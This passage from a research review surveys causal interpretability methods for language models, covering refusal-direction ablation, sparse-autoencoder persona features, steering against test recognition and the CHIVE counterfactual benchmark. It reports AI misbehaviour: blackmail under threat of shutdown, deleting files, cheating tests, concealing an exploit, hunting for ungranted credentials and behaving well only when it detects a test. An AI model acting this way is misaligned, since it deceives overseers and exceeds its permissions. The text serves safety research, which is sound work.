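| harmful versus naturally worded harmless, in layer 16 | −1.79 |

The effect in layer 16 is far larger than the effect of removing random directions, but random directions are a weak control because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, they barely overlap with anything the model uses. A direction that separates two sets of harmless prompts is a stronger control because it reflects real differences between texts, and removing it sometimes had a sizeable effect.

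The matched harmless requests also came from templates, while the harmful ones had more natural wording. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction using naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect shrank by three quarters, to about the size of the largest harmless-versus-harmless effect. They reasonably describe the direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harmfulness. Their comparison of locations is better supported, because layer 16 still had a much larger effect than layer 8.

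Layer 8 also shows the difference between finding information and finding a cause. A simple reading of its activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing the direction there changed G by only −0.10. Later layers may have restored the information. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together changed G by −6.01. This fits that explanation, but removing the direction from layer 15 alone also has a large effect.

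### From the first token to the whole answer

A model that starts with "Sure" may still refuse a sentence later, so Foo and Lee also counted how many of the original refusals became harmful answers after they ablated part of the text model.

| Model | G before | Change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
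| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

G fell by similar amounts in all four models, but their answers changed very differently. The models' starting values of G probably explain part of this, since subtracting the drop from the starting value still leaves G positive for Ultravox and DeSTA. These estimates are rough because the starting values and the drops come from separate runs. They also put Voxtral's final G below Qwen2.5-Omni's, although fewer of Voxtral's refusals became harmful answers.

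In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when people disclose suicidal thoughts, a setting where refusing can itself be unsafe. They computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, then removed it while two models responded to posts from a Reddit support forum. They used another model to judge whether each complete response refused to engage, whether it contained any of 29 possible problems, such as inaccurate information, and whether it named the risk of suicide or self-harm.

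| Model and direction removed | Refused to engage | Had at least one problem | Named the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, none | 35.3% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-mini, random | 31.4% | 47.8% | 51.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, refusal | 18.6% | 71.4% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 34.0% | 48.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 30.9% | 46.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal | 0.3% | 71.9% | 52.6% |

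The random direction had little effect, so the changes are specific to the refusal direction. They go beyond refusal, because the responses also became worse in other ways. This may be only because longer engagement gives a model more opportunities to make mistakes. The fall in naming the risk could mean that the direction carries some information about danger, or that refusals often name the risk, so fewer refusals lead to fewer mentions of it. Measuring only refusal would have missed these other changes.

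Goel and colleagues also compared responses to the same posts with and without instructions written by clinicians. The instructions reduced both refusals and problems, and moved the activations away from refusal along the refusal direction. To test whether this shift caused the improvement, they applied it when the instructions were absent and reversed it when they were present. This amounts to patching a minimal pair in both directions, but only along the refusal direction and using an average value.

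In Phi-4-mini, applying the shift without the instructions lowered refusals from 35.3% to 15.2%. Reversing the shift with the instructions present raised refusals from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of responses then had a problem. The shift therefore explains part of the fall in refusals and very little of the improvement in quality. In Llama 3.1 8B, applying the shift also reduced refusals, but random shifts of the same size reduced them by a similar amount, and reversing the shift did not bring refusals back. Without the random control, the drop in refusals from applying the shift would have looked like good evidence for the same explanation in both models.

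### When other parts compensate

Masking also happens inside a model, where later parts can compensate for a removed one. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the most likely token while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when the layer's output is replaced and the outputs of later layers can change in response.

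McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of removing a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers, it was smaller. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. MLPs that normally lower the score also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 10 points would appear to add only 3 when ablated.

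Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads from models of several sizes and families. On average, the compensation restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what was lost.

Some of it needs no backup component. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head in the last layer of the simplest kind of model they consider, the score of the correct token changes by

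(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 15, the head directly contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the compensation. The rescaling effect can be especially strong with zero ablation. In one head they examined, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping.

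Refusal may have backups too. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found refusal features that stay inactive unless earlier ones are suppressed. A small effect from ablating one part is therefore weak evidence that the part doesn't matter. A useful second test is to copy the part's activations into a run without the behaviour, because a backup cannot mask an effect that appears there. Another test is to remove the suspected backups along with the part.

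### Damage that looks like a specific effect

An ablation can also stop a behaviour by destroying something the behaviour merely requires. An agent that can no longer write a coherent email won't blackmail anyone, but the removed part may have had nothing to do with blackmail. When Foo and Lee set the whole output of the speech encoder to zero, G fell by 4.7. This confirms that the model was using the audio, but it doesn't show that the encoder determines what the model refuses, since a model that receives no speech has no harmful request to react to.

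Researchers can check for general damage by testing unrelated abilities and requiring a coherent alternative to the behaviour, not just its absence. They can also add back what they removed. Foo and Lee restored one number per prompt, the original position along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and recovered 95% of the change in G. Recovery alone proves little, because restoring everything an ablation removed would always undo it. This result is informative because one number was nearly enough, while a random direction recovered nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching and ablation with new families of prompts and with controls that patch unrelated activations.

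### Activations that the model would never produce

Every intervention described so far can give later layers a combination of numbers that no ordinary input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (ICLR 2026), Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) analyse when this matters.

Copying values from natural activations can still produce an unnatural one. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including one that adds the difference between two averages, as in the refusal experiments.

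The change is harmless to many claims if later computations ignore it. If the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and an unnatural change v satisfies Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,

so the result is exactly what it would have been without v. The same holds if later layers use only the sign of a number and the intervention changes its size. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim. One that cancels out by the end of a computation doesn't affect a claim about the final output, but it may invalidate a claim about the steps in between.

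The harmful cases can look like successful experiments. Grant and colleagues built a three-unit network that classifies an input as A if any unit is active and as B otherwise. They added the average difference between A and B to the activations for two B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
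| first B, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention succeeds both times, but for the first B input it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the class would conclude that the direction shows how the network recognises A. The same could happen when adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse a harmless request, so the refusal alone doesn't show that the model is using its normal mechanism.

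An unnatural activation may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the altered B input counts as A in some contexts, but in others it falls into a third class, which no natural input would do in those contexts. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeating it in several contexts. They also trained one patching method to keep its activations closer to natural ones, and this did not reduce the method's accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model. Smaller deviations reduce but don't eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway, and there is still no general way to tell which deviations are harmful.

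## Features that are entangled inside the model

An intervention can keep every activation within its natural range and still change several properties at once, because the direction it uses may carry more than one of them. Researchers usually compute a direction as they did for refusal, by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. Suppose each property j adds to the activation along its own direction u_j, in proportion to its strength c_j in the prompt. Then

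mean(h | set 1) − mean(h | set 2) = Σ_j [mean(c_j | set 1) − mean(c_j | set 2)] u_j.

Every property whose average strength differs between the two sets becomes part of the result, whatever name the researcher gives it.

Imagine a model whose activations have only two numbers, the first for harm and the second for rudeness. In a researcher's data, harmful requests tend to be rude, and their activations average (1, 0.8), while those of harmless requests average (0, 0.2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (1, 0.6), which the researcher labels "harm". Scaled to length 1, it is about (0.86, 0.51).

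| Request | Activation | Position along the "harm" direction | Activation after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| polite and harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| rude but harmless | (0, 1) | 0.51 | (−0.44, 0.74) |
| polite but harmful | (1, 0) | 0.86 | (0.26, −0.44) |
| rude and harmful | (1, 1) | 1.37 | (−0.18, 0.29) |

A rude but harmless request scores more than half as high as a polite but harmful one, and removing the direction changes both numbers. If this model ignores harm and refuses whenever rudeness exceeds 0.5, steering a polite, harmless request by adding (1, 0.6) still produces a refusal, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that harm causes refusal. More prompts would give a more precise estimate of (1, 0.6), not of the harm direction, (1, 0). Making both sets of prompts equally rude solves this problem, but researchers can only balance the properties they think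 of. Foo and Lee's refusal direction may be a real example, since it weakened when the harmless prompts had more natural wording.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Language models seem to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, which researchers call superposition. This can work because few concepts are relevant at any one moment, but the directions that represent the concepts can't all be at right angles. In two dimensions, three evenly spaced directions each have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with the others, so activating one concept at strength 1 also registers as −0.5 on the other two. Overlaps are usually much smaller in thousands of dimensions, but there are also many more concepts to overlap.

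A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It approximates each activation as

h = b + Σ_i f_i d_i + e,

where b is a constant, d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active that feature is, and e is the error. Training makes the error small while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The autoencoder that OpenAI built for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active at each token.

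Testing features one by one will miss a cause that lies in the error e. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a run in which the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken. Another model, trained to describe activations in words, produced descriptions of worries about a grader at about 10% of tokens. The autoencoder had no corresponding feature active, possibly because it was too small to have learned one. The descriptions may contain invented details, but Anthropic was inclined to trust them because they appeared so often.

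An autoencoder can also split one concept into several. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) cites the example of "Einstein", which may become a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Each part makes sense, but removing only one may do little because the others remain. Redundant instructions in a prompt mask each other's effects in the same way.

### Persona features

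In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's autoencoder to study why training a model on bad advice in one field makes it misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 questions from a single field, such as health or car maintenance, with either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment.

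To find the features involved, they ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity increased. They then added each of the top 1,000 to the original model. For the 40 that produced the most misalignment, they tried values from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical size of an activation and chose the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. This gave a final list of ten features.

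The strongest feature was one the researchers called the toxic persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, including a wish for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the reduction was almost complete for the model trained on insecure code but not for the one trained on bad legal advice, so the feature can't be the whole cause in every model. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short.

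Wang and colleagues also found a reason training would strengthen this feature. Adding it to the original model made the incorrect training answers more likely, and almost always made the correct ones less likely. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the training error by making the feature more active. This is better evidence for the feature's role than steering alone, because it connects the feature to the training that caused the problem.

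But the toxic persona feature can be active without causing misalignment. When only 5% of the training data was incorrect, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Adding the feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model.

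Calling the feature a "persona" is also an interpretation. The feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also distinguished jailbreaks that assign the model a transgressive character from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jailbreaks with a transgressive character may also contain more toxic language, so the feature could represent the language, the character or both.

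OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that became less active after training on bad advice. One is most active at the token that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent. Yet suppressing many of the features that worked best as remedies did little to make the original model misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes these features as protective and the toxic persona feature as a driver of misalignment.

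Strengthening the assistant feature can stop misalignment even if the feature's loss did not cause it, just as aspirin can cure a headache that was not caused by a lack of aspirin. To test whether the loss contributed, an experimenter could restore the feature to exactly the level it had before training, rather than adding a fixed amount.

### Finding features by attribution

Comparing a model before and after training shows what changed, which may not be what causes the behaviour. It also requires a closely related model that behaves well. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) start from a single misbehaving model instead.

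They first chose prompts to which a model trained on bad health advice gave sometimes misaligned and sometimes acceptable answers, and collected 35 pairs of answers to the same prompts. Next, they estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer. The direct way would be to replace the activation's component along the feature with its average value and measure how much less likely the answer became. With about two million features, this would take too many runs, so they used the slope of the loss as an approximation:

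δ = −(g·d) × [(a − ā)·d].

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The loss is minus the log probability of the answer, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. A positive δ means the feature made the answer more likely.

Suppose a feature's component is 3 units above average, and each extra unit lowers the loss of the misaligned answer by 0.2. Then δ = −(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6, so setting the component to its average would multiply that answer's probability by about e^−0.6, or 0.55. If each extra unit raises the loss of the acceptable answer by 0.1, its δ is −0.3, and the difference between the two δs is 0.9. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical. The whole difference comes from the gradients, and comparing the activations directly would not have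 revealed it.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over tokens and pairs, then selected the 100 features with the largest averages. In a separate test, they subtracted each feature from the misaligned model and added it to an aligned one, and another model graded new answers. Compared with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models, more of the selected features changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. They also compared the effects with those of random features.

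The selection could not have established this by itself. A slope describes small changes and can be badly wrong about large ones. Two features that are each enough to produce the answer may also mask each other, so that both get low scores. Choosing 100 features from two million will also pick up some by chance. And the misaligned answers may differ consistently from the acceptable ones in other ways, such as tone, which alone might give a feature a high score. Generating new answers under steering tests the behaviour itself, but it shows what a feature can do when pushed, not how much it did in the original answers.

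They repeated the procedure with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both studies, and adding it had the largest effects, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. They named it "provocative" because steering with it produced incendiary language, although the texts that activated it most were long political arguments. The two problems may share a cause, or pushing the model towards extreme language may make many kinds of bad answer more likely without being the usual cause of either problem.

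### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Internal interventions can also help determine whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, a problem that prompt edits could not solve. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Researchers steered the model away from each direction in scenarios where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence.

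| Evaluation | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned, without steering | Misaligned, highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but steering away from most of them produced misaligned actions in only 0–5% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features of the same size, a stronger control than random directions, produced none. With 100 scenarios, a rate of 1–3% for one direction could easily be chance, but 8–9% is hard to explain that way. Even the highest rate was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's 11%, so recognising tests can explain at most part of the newer model's better behaviour.

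Anthropic acknowledges that the directions might combine recognition of a test with a tendency to behave well. It considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to ethics. But a direction can represent a property that the prompts and labels don't mention. Suspicion of content, for instance, helps a model recognise a test and resist a dubious instruction in real use. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the policy. It may have stopped suspecting a test, become less wary in general or lost some of its ability to reason about consequences.

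The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering, using 1,000 responses sampled from an earlier version of the model. The features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, even among responses that did not mention a test. They probably affect ordinary behaviour to some extent, but they explain little of its variation.

Anthropic later repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using directions from larger sets of matched prompts. The control directions also came from pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. Suppressing recognition of tests moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with human misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations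 could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the effects on behaviour were again only modest so far.

Experiments on open models also raise the question of what such directions represent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B along a direction for evaluation versus deployment changed its results on three tasks, while random vectors of matching size did not. Steering also made the model worse at telling tests from real use, because it identified almost nothing as a test when steered one way and almost everything when steered the other. The direction may therefore control how readily the model answers "test" more than how well it recognises one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering makes models mention testing more often, though the size of the effect varies between models, and that strong steering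 can make Qwen3-32B return empty responses.

### Emotions or situations

Anthropic computes emotion vectors from a model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an email agent facing shutdown chose blackmail in 22% of cases. The Decoder reports that steering the model by strengthening the despair vector raised this rate, while strengthening the calm vector lowered it.

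Anthropic collected records of coding sessions in which an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers cut each record just before the destructive action and sampled new continuations. Steering with vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia, and for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before deliberation in similar records, which suggests that the effect is not merely a product of steering.

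Another section of the system card links misbehaviour to a negative emotion. The desperation vector became more active when the model repeatedly failed a task, then less active once the model found a way to cheat the tests.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. A story about a desperate character is usually also about someone with few options left. The model may represent the lack of options, and the vector may pick it up because people describe such situations in emotional language. The emotion and the situation change together in the stories, which is the same problem as with harm and rudeness.

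On this view, paranoia and perfectionism both reduce destructive actions because they go with careful work in risky situations, even though only one is an emotion. Desperation rises when the model has no way forward and falls when it finds one, even a dishonest one. Peiris also points to a task with an unprovable theorem, where the hope and satisfaction vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Their activity tracked the apparent completion of the task rather than real success.

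None of these observations is decisive. People also feel satisfied with wrong proofs, and different emotions could easily have different effects on behaviour. Peiris objects that the emotional account is hard to disprove if it allows a different emotion for each result, but one can also describe a situation to fit almost any result.

Peiris proposes distinguishing the accounts by measuring emotion vectors in two cases of concealment that Anthropic had analysed with other tools. In one, the model wrote an exploit that removed itself after running. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to a task and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. If features for concealment are active while the emotion vectors show no change, the emotion vectors miss something important for safety. A second test would apply the autoencoder to the cases of repeated failure. If features for cheating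 become active before desperation or at the same time, desperation is more likely to accompany the cause of the cheating than to be the cause.

The first test would show whether monitoring emotions is enough to detect concealment. It would be less informative about destructive actions, which emotions could still influence even if they play no part in concealment. The order of events in the second test cannot establish causation either. A more direct experiment would separate emotion from situation in the stories, so that some characters with few options stay calm and some with many despair. Researchers could then compute one vector for the emotion and another for the situation, and compare their effects on behaviour.

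A single feature can combine influences that work against each other. In one session, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active, and Anthropic found that both strengthening and weakening it reduced the searching. The model pursued the task by ordinary means when the feature was weakened, and more often declared the task unsafe and refused when it was strengthened. A researcher who only weakened the feature would conclude that it drives the searching, while one who only strengthened it would conclude that it prevents the searching. Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it.

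### When steering uses a pathway the model does not

Editing a model's activations along a direction can change its behaviour even if the model never uses that direction to produce the behaviour. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and two colleagues described how this can happen when researchers copy activations along only one direction, and called it an interpretability illusion.

Imagine activations with two numbers. The first is 1 for threatening prompts and −1 for others, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second number, but it is 0 for every ordinary prompt. A researcher tests the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 by copying a threatening prompt's position along d into the run for a harmless prompt:

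(−1, 0) + [(1, 0)·d − (−1, 0)·d] d = (−1, 0) + √2 d = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, which changes the output. This makes the direction appear to carry the threat's influence, although the model's response to threats doesn't pass through either number. Only the first number differs between the prompts, and it has no effect on the output. Because the direction combines the two numbers, the difference in the first changes the second, which does affect the output.

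One check is to copy the whole activation, which gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. If copying part of an activation has an effect but copying all of it does not, this suggests the effect is an illusion, although another part of the activation could also be cancelling a real effect.

Searching through many features for the strongest steering effect increases the risk of finding such a pathway, so evidence from runs without steering is especially valuable. The toxic persona feature became more active in misaligned models without steering, and subtracting it reduced their misalignment. The evidence is weaker for the features linked to recognising tests, because their activity without steering predicted little of Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour.

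### Several explanations that fit equally well

Suppose researchers have ruled out illusions and measured every effect perfectly. They may still be unable to say which concepts the model uses. Let a model's tendency to refuse be 2 × harm + rudeness. Someone else could describe the same model using two other quantities, hostility (harm + rudeness) and cold-bloodedness (harm − rudeness):

2 × harm + rudeness = 1.5 × hostility + 0.5 × cold-bloodedness.

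The two descriptions predict the same output for every prompt and every change to the activations, so we cannot choose between them by measuring outputs. Joshi and colleagues call a set of indistinguishable explanations an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same for every explanation in the class. The effect of replacing one activation with another is identifiable here, but the share of refusals due to harm is not, because the second description does not include harm as a quantity.

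A sparse autoencoder selects one description by favouring those with few active features. This description is often useful, but Joshi and colleagues stress that low error and readable features do not show that it is unique. They also cite work in which automatic explanations of features scored well even on random structure. New kinds of experiment can rule out some of the possible descriptions. In their analogy, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but testing them with a magnet shows that only one is magnetised.

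Another approach is to assume that changing a behaviour takes few changes to the underlying concepts. Goyal and colleagues look for causal differentiating concepts, which are those that must change for the model to switch from one kind of behaviour to another. In their example, a model reads a biography and estimates whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers "yes" for lawyers and "no" for painters. For accountants and others with middling incomes, it favours men. This gives four classes of behaviour, and the middle two differ only by gender.

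Goyal and colleagues compress the activations into a few numbers that predict the class. They also require that, for each pair of classes, changing a single number can move some example from one class to the other. They prove that this method recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and scale, under two assumptions. First, the log probability of each class must depend linearly on the concepts, up to a constant shared by all the classes. Second, for each concept, there must be a pair of classes that only that concept separates.

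In tests on artificial data with two concepts linearly related to the inputs, the recovered numbers had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.60 for two simpler methods. With three concepts and more complicated relations, the correlation was still 0.89. The researchers also applied the method to refusal in a language model, but they could not verify the assumptions there because nobody knows the true concepts.

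The second assumption is hard to satisfy for the behaviours that safety researchers study. If they record only whether an agent blackmails someone, the two classes form only one pair, so the method can identify at most one concept. Goyal and colleagues divided refusals into three classes according to their probability, which creates more pairs. Dividing by probability would not help with the two imaginary email agents, because their blackmail rate was always either 0% or 80%. In both Model A and Model B, the shutdown message and the instruction to protect the project separate the same pair of classes, so the assumption fails.

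## Testing whether a causal explanation is right

Several explanations can fit the same experimental results, and researchers usually can't check them against a known cause. Instead, they test whether an explanation predicts the results of new interventions, plant a cause themselves and see whether an investigator can find it, or see whether methods that work in different ways agree. A wrong explanation can still pass any of these checks.

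### Predicting the results of new edits

A good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. They measure it as

uplift = score of a predictor with the explanation − score of the same predictor without it.

The subtraction is necessary because a capable reader can often guess the result from the transcript alone.

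Adam Karvonen and three colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to apply this standard to thousands of behaviours. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, describes the system's four steps.

1. The target model responds 30 times to each of a large set of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. An investigating model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes the yes/no question that a classifier will use to count the behaviour.
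3. The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, draws new responses after each, and records how the behaviour rate changes.
4. A judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, max, rounds down, and adds its second parameter, min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

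The result of an edit can also contradict a model's stated reason. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it always chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list. Its chain of thought described the cartoon as a big hit. With the cartoon at the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

A language model writes the explanations, and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results as the correct answers instead. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out claims in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator had considered each one promising enough to test.

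The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces labelling errors due to chance but doesn't eliminate them. With 30 responses per side and rates near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 25 points either side of the measured change, so a real change of 40 points could be measured as 15. To reduce this risk, the researchers repeated each edit and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that failed to reproduce.

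### What happens to bundled edits

CHIVE also filters out compound treatments. A judge compares the original prompt with the edited one, without seeing the results, and flags any edit that changed more than one thing. Some investigators had tested several factors together, and some edits to long transcripts had changed other details by accident. The filter removed about another 10% of the claims.

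The filter makes the remaining claims easier to interpret, but it also removes the hardest cases in studies of unsafe behaviour. For example, it should discard a shutdown message that contains both a threat and a deadline. A method that predicts the remaining claims well may therefore still be unable to separate bundled causes. The judge also compares texts, so it could easily pass an edit that changes only one phrase but alters several of the model's inferences.

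Karvonen and colleagues repeated their main tests without any of the filters, which raised the number of claims about Gemma from 1,294 to 4,433, and reached the same conclusions. But the label for a bundled edit covers only whether the whole edit mattered, so this larger test can't show whether a method identifies the responsible part.

Masking remains a problem too. The imaginary Model B blackmails when it has either of two reasons, so deleting the shutdown message does not change the blackmail rate if the other reason is present. The claim that the deletion changes the rate is then correctly labelled false, but that label is not evidence against the shutdown message being a cause.

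### Tools that read activations

The researchers used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in words. The third is a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. A predicting model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without any tool or with up to five calls to one of them.

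The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| with activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| with natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
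| with sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More tool calls, other settings and an overnight search for better instructions did not change the result.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned the edited property and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. The predictor needed the connection between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated explicitly for only 3 of 479 true claims.

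Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. The name was a default value in the description of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that the default didn't matter. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

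Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution about this result. Most of the behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories, and more sophisticated misbehaviour may have clearer internal representations. The test also allows only tools that read activations. It excludes steering and activation patching because they come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. Finally, anyone who can sample from the model can run the edit instead of predicting its result, so the test is only a stand-in for cases where no clean edit exists.

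One of the researchers develops this last point in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. Suppose a model refrains from seriously harming someone because it has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested. Prompt edits could in principle reveal this, but it is hard to write a believable scenario in which a model has the chance to kill a person. The researcher expects internal tools to be most useful in such cases, but had also thought they might help with CHIVE's claims, and so treats the result as evidence against their usefulness.

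Developers often use such tools to support claims about what a model believed, for example that it thought bypassing a permission check was legitimate. Such a belief is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it believed otherwise, which is also a causal claim. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an intervention confirms them. This seems right, since the tools failed on easier questions whose answers were known.

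### Training models to predict their own behaviour

CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict from their own transcripts whether a given edit would change their behaviour, using roughly 40,000 claims for each model. On new claims, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

The training carried over to a different task, in which users gave their own opinion before asking who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The models were asked whether removing the opinion would change their answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and in 9% of those where it had not.

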